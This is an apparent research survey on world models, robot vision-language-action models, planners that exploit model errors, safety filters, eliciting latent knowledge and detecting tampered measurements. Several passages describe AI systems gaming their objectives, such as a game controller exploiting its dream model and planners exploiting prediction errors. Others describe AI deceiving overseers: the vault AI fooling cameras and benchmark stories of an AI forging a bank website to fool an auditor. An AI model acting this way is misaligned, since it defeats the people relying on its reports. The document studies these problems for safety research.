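A model may also predict well without having learned the law behind what it predicts. For instance, it could continue a planet's orbit from the shape of the path so far without representing gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive bias probe. Researchers propose a law, create many small artificial datasets consistent with it, fit the model to each, and examine how it extends the pattern to new inputs.

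Inductive bias here means the kind of pattern a model favours when the data allow several. Suppose two histories leave a planet at the same position with the same velocity. Under Newton's laws, both lead to the same future, so a model that has learned those laws should tend to treat the two histories alike in a new task. Models trained on orbits predicted orbits well but did not apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted them to other physics problems.

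This test is meant to show how a model uses its knowledge, which an ordinary probe can't do. However, it needs a proposed law to test against, and a failure rules out only that law. The model may have learned another regularity that works just as well on its training data.

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, found a similar mismatch in world models for control. They measured whether the latent state a model predicts one second ahead agrees with the one its encoder computes once that second has passed. The score is an R² in percent, averaged over three simulated tasks. The rewards are out of 1,000:

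| Model | Parameters | Agreement after 1 s | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52.3 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 15.5 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 18 million | 0.0 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 0.3 million | 97.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 earned high rewards on all three tasks even though it predicted its own latent states poorly. A developer who looked only at its rewards would have no reason to suspect that its rollouts were unreliable. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, though, because they learned from their own attempts at the tasks, while the test episodes consisted of random movements.

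World2vec learns how fast the latent state z changes under an action a, and adds up small steps:

next z = z + Δt · f(z, a)

Training compares the rollout with the real outcome at each of 10 to 40 steps, which exposes small errors that accumulate. In one version, increasing the number of steps from 1 to 20 raised agreement from 59% to 90% on the pendulum and from zero to 86% on CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole.

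High agreement doesn't mean the latent state is complete. In the same version, trained with 40 steps on CartPole, rollouts and encodings agreed at 88.9%, but a decoder could recover only 38.9% of the variation in the cart's and pole's true state. An encoder can make prediction easier by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. If it leaves out the solvent bottle in the corridor, the rollout and the state used to check it agree because both are missing the bottle.

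Schmidt and colleagues also recovered readable equations. They restricted f to a sum of a few simple terms, such as products of two latent coordinates, and trained it on 71 chaotic systems. This version predicted about as well as an unrestricted network. For one system, chosen from the ten best, they converted the learned equations into physical coordinates and compared them with the true ones.

The equations provide far more than a probe does, because they describe how the state evolves as well as what it contains. But the conversion needed the true states, which engineers wouldn't have for an unfamiliar environment. The inputs were lists of 50 numbers computed from those states, and included no camera images or actions. Nobody has yet recovered such equations from a robot's camera.

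### Robot models that follow instructions

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into the robot's next movements. Developers usually make one by training a vision-language model further on recorded robot movements. A typical VLA doesn't compare the predicted results of different plans before acting, so engineers have no rejected plans to examine when it makes a mistake.

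Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that much of the original model's vocabulary survives this training. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = Σ (activation of neuron i) × (fixed vector of neuron i)

Each fixed vector makes certain tokens more likely, so a researcher can interpret it much as they would interpret an activation with the logit lens. Fewer than a quarter of the neurons had switched to promoting robot actions, and many others still promoted groups of related words. The researchers selected 10 or 20 neurons connected with "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulations with the model OpenVLA, doing this to the "fast" neurons produced movements 28% larger on average than doing it to the "slow" ones.

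Häon and colleagues then tried the method on a real arm with another model, π₀-FAST, running ten trials per condition. Steering with neurons for "low" made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and steering with neurons for "slow" shortened the predicted movements. Neurons for "high" and "fast" had almost no effect. The speed result is weaker evidence than the height result, because in the speed test the arm always carried out the unsteered movement while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. In both tasks, steering had more effect than adding the word to the instruction. They also point out that the same group of neurons may represent both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", which is a serious ambiguity for a safety control.

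A much larger study shows how sparse autoencoders, a standard tool, can fail on these models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five VLAs in more than 420,000 trials, mostly simulated. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, replaced the activations with the reconstructions, and checked whether the robot could still do its task. One model, π₀.₅, processes 50 action tokens at a time. When the researchers averaged over these tokens, the model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance.

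Averaging removes the order of events. An arm that moves down 10 centimetres and then up 10 centimetres has the same average movement as one that stays still. The good reconstruction score is misleading because the few percent that the reconstruction misses may include what the robot needs. The effect varies by design, however. OpenVLA-OFT also needed separate tokens, SmolVLA worked equally well with averages, and X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 still worked with averages when the researchers inserted the reconstruction differently.

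Grant and colleagues also recorded activations while a robot did one task, then inserted them while it was in a different scene with a different instruction. Excluding near-ties, π₀.₅'s movements were closer to the recorded task than to the requested one in 99.6% of cases, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. The researchers ran 50 trials on a real arm, inserting the activations after moving the target object 10–15 centimetres. The hand went to the old position every time, and either picked up whatever block was there or closed on nothing.

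The researchers conclude that the activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates rather than a concept such as "pick up the cup". But they overwrote the activations of all 50 action tokens in π₀.₅'s last two layers, which left almost no later computation to adapt the movement to a new scene. Some replay of the movement was therefore likely, whatever the earlier layers represent. The unaltered model's behaviour is better evidence for their view, because moving the basket just five centimetres made the model drop a can of soup on the floor.

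Instructions affect robot models less than the models' design suggests. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.0% of trials on one set of tasks, compared with 99.2% with one. On another set, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 98.8% to 12.0%. Grant and colleagues explain that language influences behavior mainly when the scene leaves the goal ambiguous. A robot that appears to follow instructions in a tidy test scene may therefore just be doing the usual task for that scene.

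Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined how π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 process instructions. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways, ranging from synonyms to an empty string. To find the layers that matter, they replaced one layer's activations in the corrupted run with those from the run with the correct instruction, then measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they also tried a gradient-based estimate that needs less compute and is related to the one Nikankin and colleagues used to find circuits.

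The estimate's correlation with the measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π₀.₅, which makes it practically useless for π₀.₅. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly with the activation. At several of π₀.₅'s layers, it predicted that reversing a direction word would have almost no effect, when the real effect was large.

Swapping words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T's predicted movements, but CKA, a measure of the overall similarity of its activations, hardly changed. A monitor that looks for unusual activations could therefore miss a one-word change that sends the arm in the wrong direction.

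Naming an object that wasn't in the scene affected GR00T's predictions about as little as using a synonym. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the predictions only with recorded demonstrations and never let the robot act on the corrupted instructions, so their results don't show whether GR00T would stop or reach for a different object if told to pick up one that isn't there.

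## How planning turns a world model's errors into unsafe actions

A world model can predict well on average and still lead a robot to choose a bad plan. The plan with the best predicted result may be good, or it may rank first only because the model is wrong about it. Errors also grow along each rollout, since each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

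Suppose a planner compares n plans that are all truly worth 0. The model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Any single estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the highest. The chance that all n estimates fall below a value t is

Φ(t/σ)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This gives the distribution of the highest estimate, and its mean is the amount by which the planner overrates its choice: about 1.5σ for 10 plans, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000.

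Real plans differ in value, which helps. If their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, the share of a plan's apparent advantage that is real is on average

s² / (s² + σ²)

This is 90% when s is three times σ, but only 50% when the two are equal. Once a search has discarded the obviously bad plans, the remaining plans have similar values, so s is small and the planner's choice depends largely on errors.

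*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one, without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans considered. The chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2g above the best plan's true cost.

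The gap g depends on the plans the planner considers, but developers usually measure a model's average error on recorded data. In experiments by You and colleagues, average one-step error did not explain a 14-point spread in success between training runs. Overestimating the cost of the best plan can make the planner reject it, so their formula contradicts their claim that only underestimates do harm. Underestimates are usually worse for safety, though, because they make dangerous plans appear to have a low cost.

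### How errors grow along a rollout

Let ε be the largest error the model adds in one step, and suppose each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. The error is then at most ε after one step and Lε + ε after two. After H steps, it is at most

ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1.1 and H = 50, this is about 1,160ε. A model that misplaces a gripper by up to a millimetre per step could be wrong by more than a metre after 50 steps.

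The growth depends heavily on L. Small differences grow for a ball on a ridge (L above 1) and shrink for a ball in a bowl (L below 1). With L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε. These figures are upper limits, and the actual error can be smaller because errors in different directions partly cancel.

A robot that replans after every action, like the arm controlled by V-JEPA 2, starts each rollout from a new camera image, so its errors have less time to build up. A policy trained on imagined rollouts gets no such correction during a rollout. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors accumulate in such training and that the policy can exploit them. *WoVR+* (2026) lists current remedies, including shorter rollouts and updating the world model as the policy changes. Cutting the rollout in the example to 10 steps lowers the limit on accumulated error from 1,160ε to 16ε, but the prediction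 then ends before a hazard 30 steps ahead.

Selection also makes the error at each step larger. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that use the model's gradients to improve a series of actions. Nothing keeps those actions close to the training data, so the search often moves into states that were rare or absent in training, where the model's errors are large. The proposed remedy is to correct the planner's predicted trajectories and retrain the model on them, which requires a safe place to test what the actions really do.

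### An agent trained in a dream

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game where an agent dodges fireballs. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions, which they called a dream. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the game.

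In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the dream's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which made such weaknesses easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream harder to exploit by raising its temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next state. These are the average scores:

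| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect dream scores did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. At the two highest temperatures, the dream was harder than the real game, and the controllers scored higher in the game.

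The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the result at temperature 0.10, because the controller's own movements produced the error. At 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour would have earned a high score. The remedy also depended on scores from the real game, which were the only way to tell that 1.15 was the best of the five settings. Running such tests is easy in a video game but can be dangerous with a robot.

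### Longer searches, worse plans

Recent models make much better predictions, but planners still exploit their errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested published world models by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. On a navigation task called Wall, the planner searched much as V-JEPA 2's does, with 300 action sequences per round. Its plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though their predicted cost kept falling.

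They also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two plans was real. It fell from 85% after 10 rounds to 44% after 20, the kind of decline the formula with s and σ predicts for a narrowing search.

Tian and colleagues then measured how often a planner's final plan failed on problems the planner had solved at some point. The failure rate was 14–68% in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six, so exploitation is common but not universal. The rate on Wall was high because the stored positions in the training data showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the video frames. Correcting them cut the rate from 52% to 5%. But the rate was also 16–17% on a task with a robot arm and a cube, and 47% on one where a jointed arm reaches for a target.

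The model's output gave little warning that a plan would fail. Tian and colleagues tested scores such as the predicted cost and the distance of the predicted final state from the training data. Given one failed plan and one successful plan, no score picked out the failed one more than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the planner had searched for predictions that looked successful, the failed plans looked successful too.

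*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that better training can't remove the problem completely. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the order is reversed in the real environment. If the set of possible policies is large enough, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all the same. Some of these reversals matter little, because the definition also counts those between two almost equally good policies. The paper therefore defines a weaker requirement that tolerates small losses, and derives a planning horizon within which a model can meet it.

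### Hazards a model cannot detect or foresee

The errors so far are in predicting what happens after an action. A planner can also start from a latent state that omits the hazard, as the delivery robot did with the bottle of solvent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied two such problems on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the situation is already unsafe. In a prediction gap, the model can detect a failure once it happens but can't predict it.

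In the experiment on the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows melting but not temperature. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. They used each model to train a safety filter, which replaces the robot's normal action when it predicts a failure. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

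The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but it left the pan on the hotplate because its world model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. A filter therefore has to learn what to do about a hazard as well as when to act.

To test the prediction gap, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

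Kim and colleagues propose a test that can reveal an estimation gap before anyone deploys the robot:

share of uncertainty removed = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y) measures the uncertainty about whether a situation is safe, and I(Y; X) is the part of it that the observation X removes. For the wax, the share removed, estimated with a probe on the encoder's output, was 22% with colour images and 80% with infrared images. Accuracy showed this difference much less clearly, at 87% and 97%, because most of the situations were safe. For the rice, colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty, since they clearly show a spill that has already happened. This test therefore can't detect a prediction gap. Detecting one requires comparing rollouts with real outcomes.

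The remedies reduced the danger but made the robot more cautious. For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict infrared images from colour ones, then ran it with the colour camera alone. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared. The model had apparently learned what lifting does, even though colour images didn't show the temperature.

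For the rice, Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from past failures. Using 50 recorded spills, they chose a threshold at which the robot would accept about 12% of such pours. Both models then let the robot spill rice from a full bottle in 14% of trials. But the colour-only model let it pour from a harmless empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the model with touch. The 12% limit holds only if new pours resemble the recorded ones. The researchers also knew which information was missing, whereas in an unfamiliar kitchen perhaps nobody would know that the robot needs a thermometer.

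### Defences and what they assume

A planner can add a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × estimated uncertainty

Penalizing uncertainty works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe settings in which unreliable estimates made performance worse. They also point out that estimates that are reliable on average may be unreliable for the plans a planner selects. The planner picks the plan with the lowest cost after the penalty is added, and that plan may be one whose cost and uncertainty are both underestimated.

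One common estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately. The planner penalises plans on which they disagree, or averages their predictions. If the errors of k models have a correlation of ρ, averaging them changes the standard deviation from σ to

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the scores of four models with unrelated errors halves the error's standard deviation, so the best-looking of 1,000 plans is overrated by 1.6σ instead of 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single model's error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the plan is overrated by 2.6σ, and adding more models can't bring this below 2.3σ. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, which raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 61%. If all five learned from the same incorrect positions, they may have agreed on some errors.

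Tian and colleagues' own method did better, raising success on Wall to 76% with almost no extra planning time. A small network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. This check catches a wrong prediction only if it is also inconsistent with the planned actions. A prediction that gets the movement right but omits a bottle in the way would pass. The method can also hurt performance where it isn't needed, as on one task where success fell from 67% to 52%.

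A planner can use a learned measure of harm to reject plans predicted to exceed a limit, but this works only for hazards that the developer anticipated and the model predicts correctly. A limit on average harm can also allow rare but severe harm. For example, an average limit of 1 per trip permits a plan that causes harm of 100 on one trip in 100 and none on the others.

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested a planner in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables with known rules. The planner simulates each action and rejects those whose predicted outcomes are unsafe. Madapathi scaled violation rates so that a planner simulating the true rules scored 0 and one assuming nothing would change scored 1. The best learned model scored 0.25 with 10 variables and 0.41 with 20. Telling that model which variables affect which others lowered its 10-variable score only to 0.24. Each planner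 chose among only six actions, so the test gives little evidence about what a larger search would find.

A shield checks the chosen action just before the robot carries it out and switches to a backup, such as braking, if the action looks unsafe. It can guarantee safety only if the backup works from the robot's current state. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, and a quarter-second delay adds half a metre. If the shield correctly detects the danger only 1.2 metres from an obstacle, the robot can't stop in time. A shield that relies on the same latent state as the planner will also miss any hazard that the state omits.

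Latent safety filters, like the one on the wax-melting robot, judge actions inside the world model. For a latent state z and action a, Kim and colleagues' filter learns a safety value:

Q(z, a) = min{ r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here r is the safety margin in state z (negative if the state is unsafe), and z′ is the predicted next state. Q is therefore the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. When Q is too low for the planned action, the filter substitutes the action with the highest Q. Every term comes from the model, so the filter's reliability depends on how accurate the model's latent states and predictions are.

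In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that changes a robot's behaviour as little as possible. An existing controller suggests a plan, and its unchanged world model predicts the resulting states. A small added network, trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, scores the risk of each part of the plan. If every part scores below a threshold, the robot carries out the plan unaltered. Otherwise, the system searches about 400 alternatives, discards those above the same threshold and picks the remaining one closest to the original. If none passes, it stops or takes the alternative with the lowest risk score, depending on its settings.

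The definition of "closest" matters. Suppose the original action moves a distance v straight into a wall, and the safe alternatives move a distance w along it. The usual squared distance, v² + w², is smallest at w = 0, so the robot stops and never reaches its goal. Deng and colleagues add a term for the change in step length:

v² + w² + (w − v)²

This is smallest at w = v/2, so the robot keeps moving along the wall.

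They count a safe arrival when the robot reaches its goal without breaking a safety rule on the way. The table shows the results on three simulated tasks, in percent:

| Task | Safe arrivals, before | Safe arrivals, after | Violations, before | Violations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms joined by a door | 75.5 | 88.2 | 21.5 | 2.3 |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 8.5 | 50.2 | 84.5 | 37.8 |
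| Unfamiliar mazes | 50.0 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 8.6 |

These are large improvements, but the jointed arm still broke a rule in more than a third of its attempts. An older approach that switches to a separate recovery controller arrived safely at almost the same rate on that task and broke a rule in only 22% of attempts. The filter may also be prone to selection errors, because it picks the acceptable plan closest to a rejected one. Such a plan probably lies near the threshold, where even a small underestimate of risk can lead the filter to accept an unsafe plan. Deng and colleagues prove that skipping the search when a plan is already below the threshold gives the same behaviour as searching every time. This saves computation but doesn't guarantee that the plans are safe.

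### When the tester shares the policy's errors

When a world model tests a policy, the chance that a dangerous mistake gets through is

P(policy makes the mistake) × P(tester misses it, given that the policy makes it)

If a policy fails in 10% of situations, its tester makes errors in 10%, and the failures and errors are unrelated, the tester will miss a policy failure in 1% of situations. If the tester misses 80% of the policy's failures, that rises to 8%, even if the tester's overall error rate is still 10%. Shared training data can cause this overlap, as when a robot and its tester both learned from recordings of empty corridors. Sharing parameters can have the same effect, because both systems start with the same features and blind spots. Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure.

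*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies' success rates in world models with their success rates in a conventional simulator. Two existing world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. Liu and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts and so teach a model little about what happens after a mistake. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports the same bias on other tasks. World models often showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object, so a person watching the generated video would have counted the attempt as a success.

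Both papers reduced the bias with further training. In *DreamTrue*, the average error in estimated success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues added recordings of failed attempts and trained their world model on its own rollouts. They also trained a second network to detect differences between those rollouts and what happened after the same actions in reality. Given one successful and one failed series of actions, the original model ranked the successful one higher 71% of the time. The added recordings and rollout training raised this to 79%, and the second network raised it to 85%.

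The world model in *GroundedDream* and one of the policies it tested both started from Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge. Liu and colleagues didn't isolate how much of the overestimation came from this shared origin. To measure this, researchers could test the same policy with two equally accurate world models, only one of which shares the policy's starting parameters, and compare which failures each model misses.

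Training a policy inside a world model makes that model unreliable for evaluating the policy, even if the two share no parameters, because training favours whatever the model scores highly, whether or not the score is correct. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the controllers that scored highest in the world model failed in the real game. Liu and colleagues also trained policies in their world model, but measured the results in the simulator and on a real robot. On the robot, the average success rate over four tasks was 20 percentage points higher than before this training, and 12 points higher than after the same training in the uncorrected world model.

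## Getting a system to report what its world model knows

Even when its world model predicts every camera frame correctly, a planner can also choose a bad plan. If people judge plans by the predicted footage, they may prefer one that interferes with the camera. The model probably has to represent the interference to predict the resulting footage, but the footage doesn't show it. The problem of getting such information out of a model is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report of that title by Christiano, Cotra and Xu from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group.

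### Two reporters that fit the same labels

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its world model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage people rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, would look fine. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

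They would rather ask the model. They give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the computation the predictor has already done:

answer = R(z, q)

Here z is the predictor's latent state and q is a question, for example "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations they understand, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in situations they don't understand.

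At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the part of z that represents where the diamond is and puts it into words. A human simulator extracts the predicted footage v(z) and works out what a person watching it would answer:

R(z, q) = H(v(z), q)

where H is the person's way of reaching an answer. The two reporters differ only when the footage is misleading:

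| Footage | Reality | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamond on the pedestal | diamond is there | yes | yes | yes |
| robber carries it off | diamond is gone | no | no | no |
| diamond on the pedestal | diamond is gone, picture in front of the lens | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contains no undetected thefts, both reporters fit the labels perfectly and training may produce either. If it contains some, the wrong reporter fits the labels better. With 20 undetected thefts among 10,000 labelled cases, the direct translator would be marked wrong 20 times and the human simulator never. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't change this.

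Christiano and colleagues say, roughly, that a model "knows" a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so. They have no formal definition. They limit themselves to concrete questions with clear answers, so the reporter doesn't have to explain ideas that people have never had.

A direct translator can report only what the predictor has represented, so it couldn't have revealed the bottle of solvent missing from the delivery robot's latent state. *Is ELK enough?* describes situations in which even a direct translator would answer "yes" regardless of where the diamond was, although the plan contained all the information needed to find it.

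### Proposed fixes and how they could fail

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works no matter how the predictor represents the world. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. A rejected method may therefore still work on real systems.

Taking labels from someone who knows the truth would rule out some faulty reporters, but not all. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that other people miss, and then label the result. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But if the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them, a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for all 100 would still match every label. It would fail only when the AI used a weakness that no person could think of, such as an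 obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors. Giving the operator AI assistants would extend the range of attacks that people understand, but the reporter could still fail beyond that range.

Another fix penalises complicated reporters:

loss = errors on the labels + λ × complexity of the reporter

A human simulator has to contain a person's whole way of understanding the world, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. With a small predictor, the dictionary should be simpler than the simulator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room atom by atom, the dictionary has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and at some point simulating a person becomes simpler. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising computing time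 more promising, because a direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. They couldn't rule out that this would work with cleverly chosen training data.

ARC then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One of the more intuitive ideas was to require continuity. In the example, a robber takes one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then halves the time on each new attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames, too fast for the camera to record. A direct translator reports the diamond stolen every time, while a human simulator reports it stolen nine times and then safe, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when z barely changes.

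However, z may not change smoothly when the world does. If a predictor represented the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change z but would greatly change what it described. This problem matters less for most world models, because they use continuous vectors. But correct answers can also jump. A tiny difference in speed can determine which side of a ridge a rolling ball ends up on, and a penalty on jumps would penalize correct reporters in such cases.

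### Whether a model's concepts match ours

Christiano and colleagues worried most about a predictor whose concepts are so unlike ours that nothing in z corresponds neatly to "diamond". They thought it possible that language models mostly use human concepts, and equally possible that some of the models' computation has no short explanation.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has done much to develop a more hopeful view, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the most efficient ways of summarising the world depend much more on the world than on who is summarising it. To predict where a diamond will be tomorrow, for example, you need to know where it is now and whether anyone is likely to move it, but not the positions of its atoms. The same is true for a neural network, so people and networks should both end up with something like the concept of an object. If the hypothesis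 is right, the dictionary a direct translator needs could be fairly short. The convergence hypothesis of Huh and colleagues makes a related prediction about different networks, and the evidence for it is much better for broad categories than for fine distinctions.

Thane Ruthenis, who also won one of ARC's prizes, argues that interpreting an AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if developers couldn't read its plans and values. Developers struggle to give an AI goals about the world and not just about its sensor readings. With a readable world model, they could find the concept they cared about and build a new agent around it. Ruthenis expects this to be hard, but easier than reading plans or values.

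Part of the case for that rests on natural abstractions, and the rest on how a capable system has to store what it learns. Suppose an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them. A heated argument may distract the opponent from the game, and the opponent's moves may show how they think, so the AI does best if both activities draw on the same information. A planner needs access to all of that information because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. Information that so many processes read and update should have a consistent format, and researchers who worked out that format could read everything at once instead of one feature at a time.

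Current models show little sign of the single readable format that Ruthenis predicts. Ruthenis concedes that editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes what the model writes about the tower, but doesn't make it mention the tower when writing about Rome. V-JEPA 2 spreads a ball's direction across dozens of dimensions, which doesn't suggest a single format either. Ruthenis's argument is about much more capable systems, so these findings don't refute the prediction, but there is little evidence for it so far.

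Critics replied that two agents can have the same world model and want different things. Ruthenis agrees, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to produce paperclips, but says the readable world model would be used to build a different agent. This answers the objection to reading the first AI's world model, but someone would still have to make the new agent care about the right concept.

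The objection about concepts is more serious. Even a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't imply that people can understand every concept a model uses. The hypothesis makes shared concepts likely for things that matter to both people and models, such as trees and dogs. A model may have several concepts that roughly fit one human word. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a diamond is visible in the vault" are true in nearly all the same cases, and someone who picks the second by mistake ends up with the human simulator again. ARC's restriction to concrete questions helps with concepts that people lack, because the reporter never has to explain them, but it doesn't help with choosing between near matches.

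### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into an experiment. The diamond is an object in a Python list. A "robber" and a "protector" run short code snippets that may remove it, and three measurements check whether it's still there, for instance by printing the list and looking for the word "Diamond". Tampering code can falsify the measurements by making the list print "Diamond" whatever it contains.

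Each of the eight versions has training data from 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. The detection methods then had to separate real successes from fake ones without labels to distinguish them. A method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

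One of the better methods uses failed tampering attempts. When only some of the three measurements indicate a diamond, something odd has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell programs with these mixed measurements from trusted ones, then used it to look for similar signs in programs where all three measurements agreed. This wouldn't work against an AI that always fooled every sensor, because there would be no failed attempts to learn from.

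On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, but it is unclear how well they did overall. All four are far below a probe trained on the true labels according to the paper's discussion, but close to the probe according to its summary table.

The results on other data were clearly worse. In one set of stories written by GPT-4, an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes fools the auditor instead, for example with a forged bank website. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits above real ones. ARC started from this training strategy, and here it generalised in the wrong direction. The probes had not necessarily learned to simulate a human, and may have picked up another feature that correlated with fakery. In another dataset, the fakes were programs that passed every test but were wrong, such as an "addition"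 function that doubles its first input and is tested only on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The simple baselines beat the more elaborate methods on this dataset.

### Probes for truth and models that answer questions about activations

A truthfulness probe is a reporter that answers one fixed question, "Is this true?" *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still read the correct answer. This is encouraging for cases where a model's output contradicts what it represents. But the researchers knew the correct answers, so the test can't distinguish a probe that reports what the model knows from one that reports what an informed person would believe.

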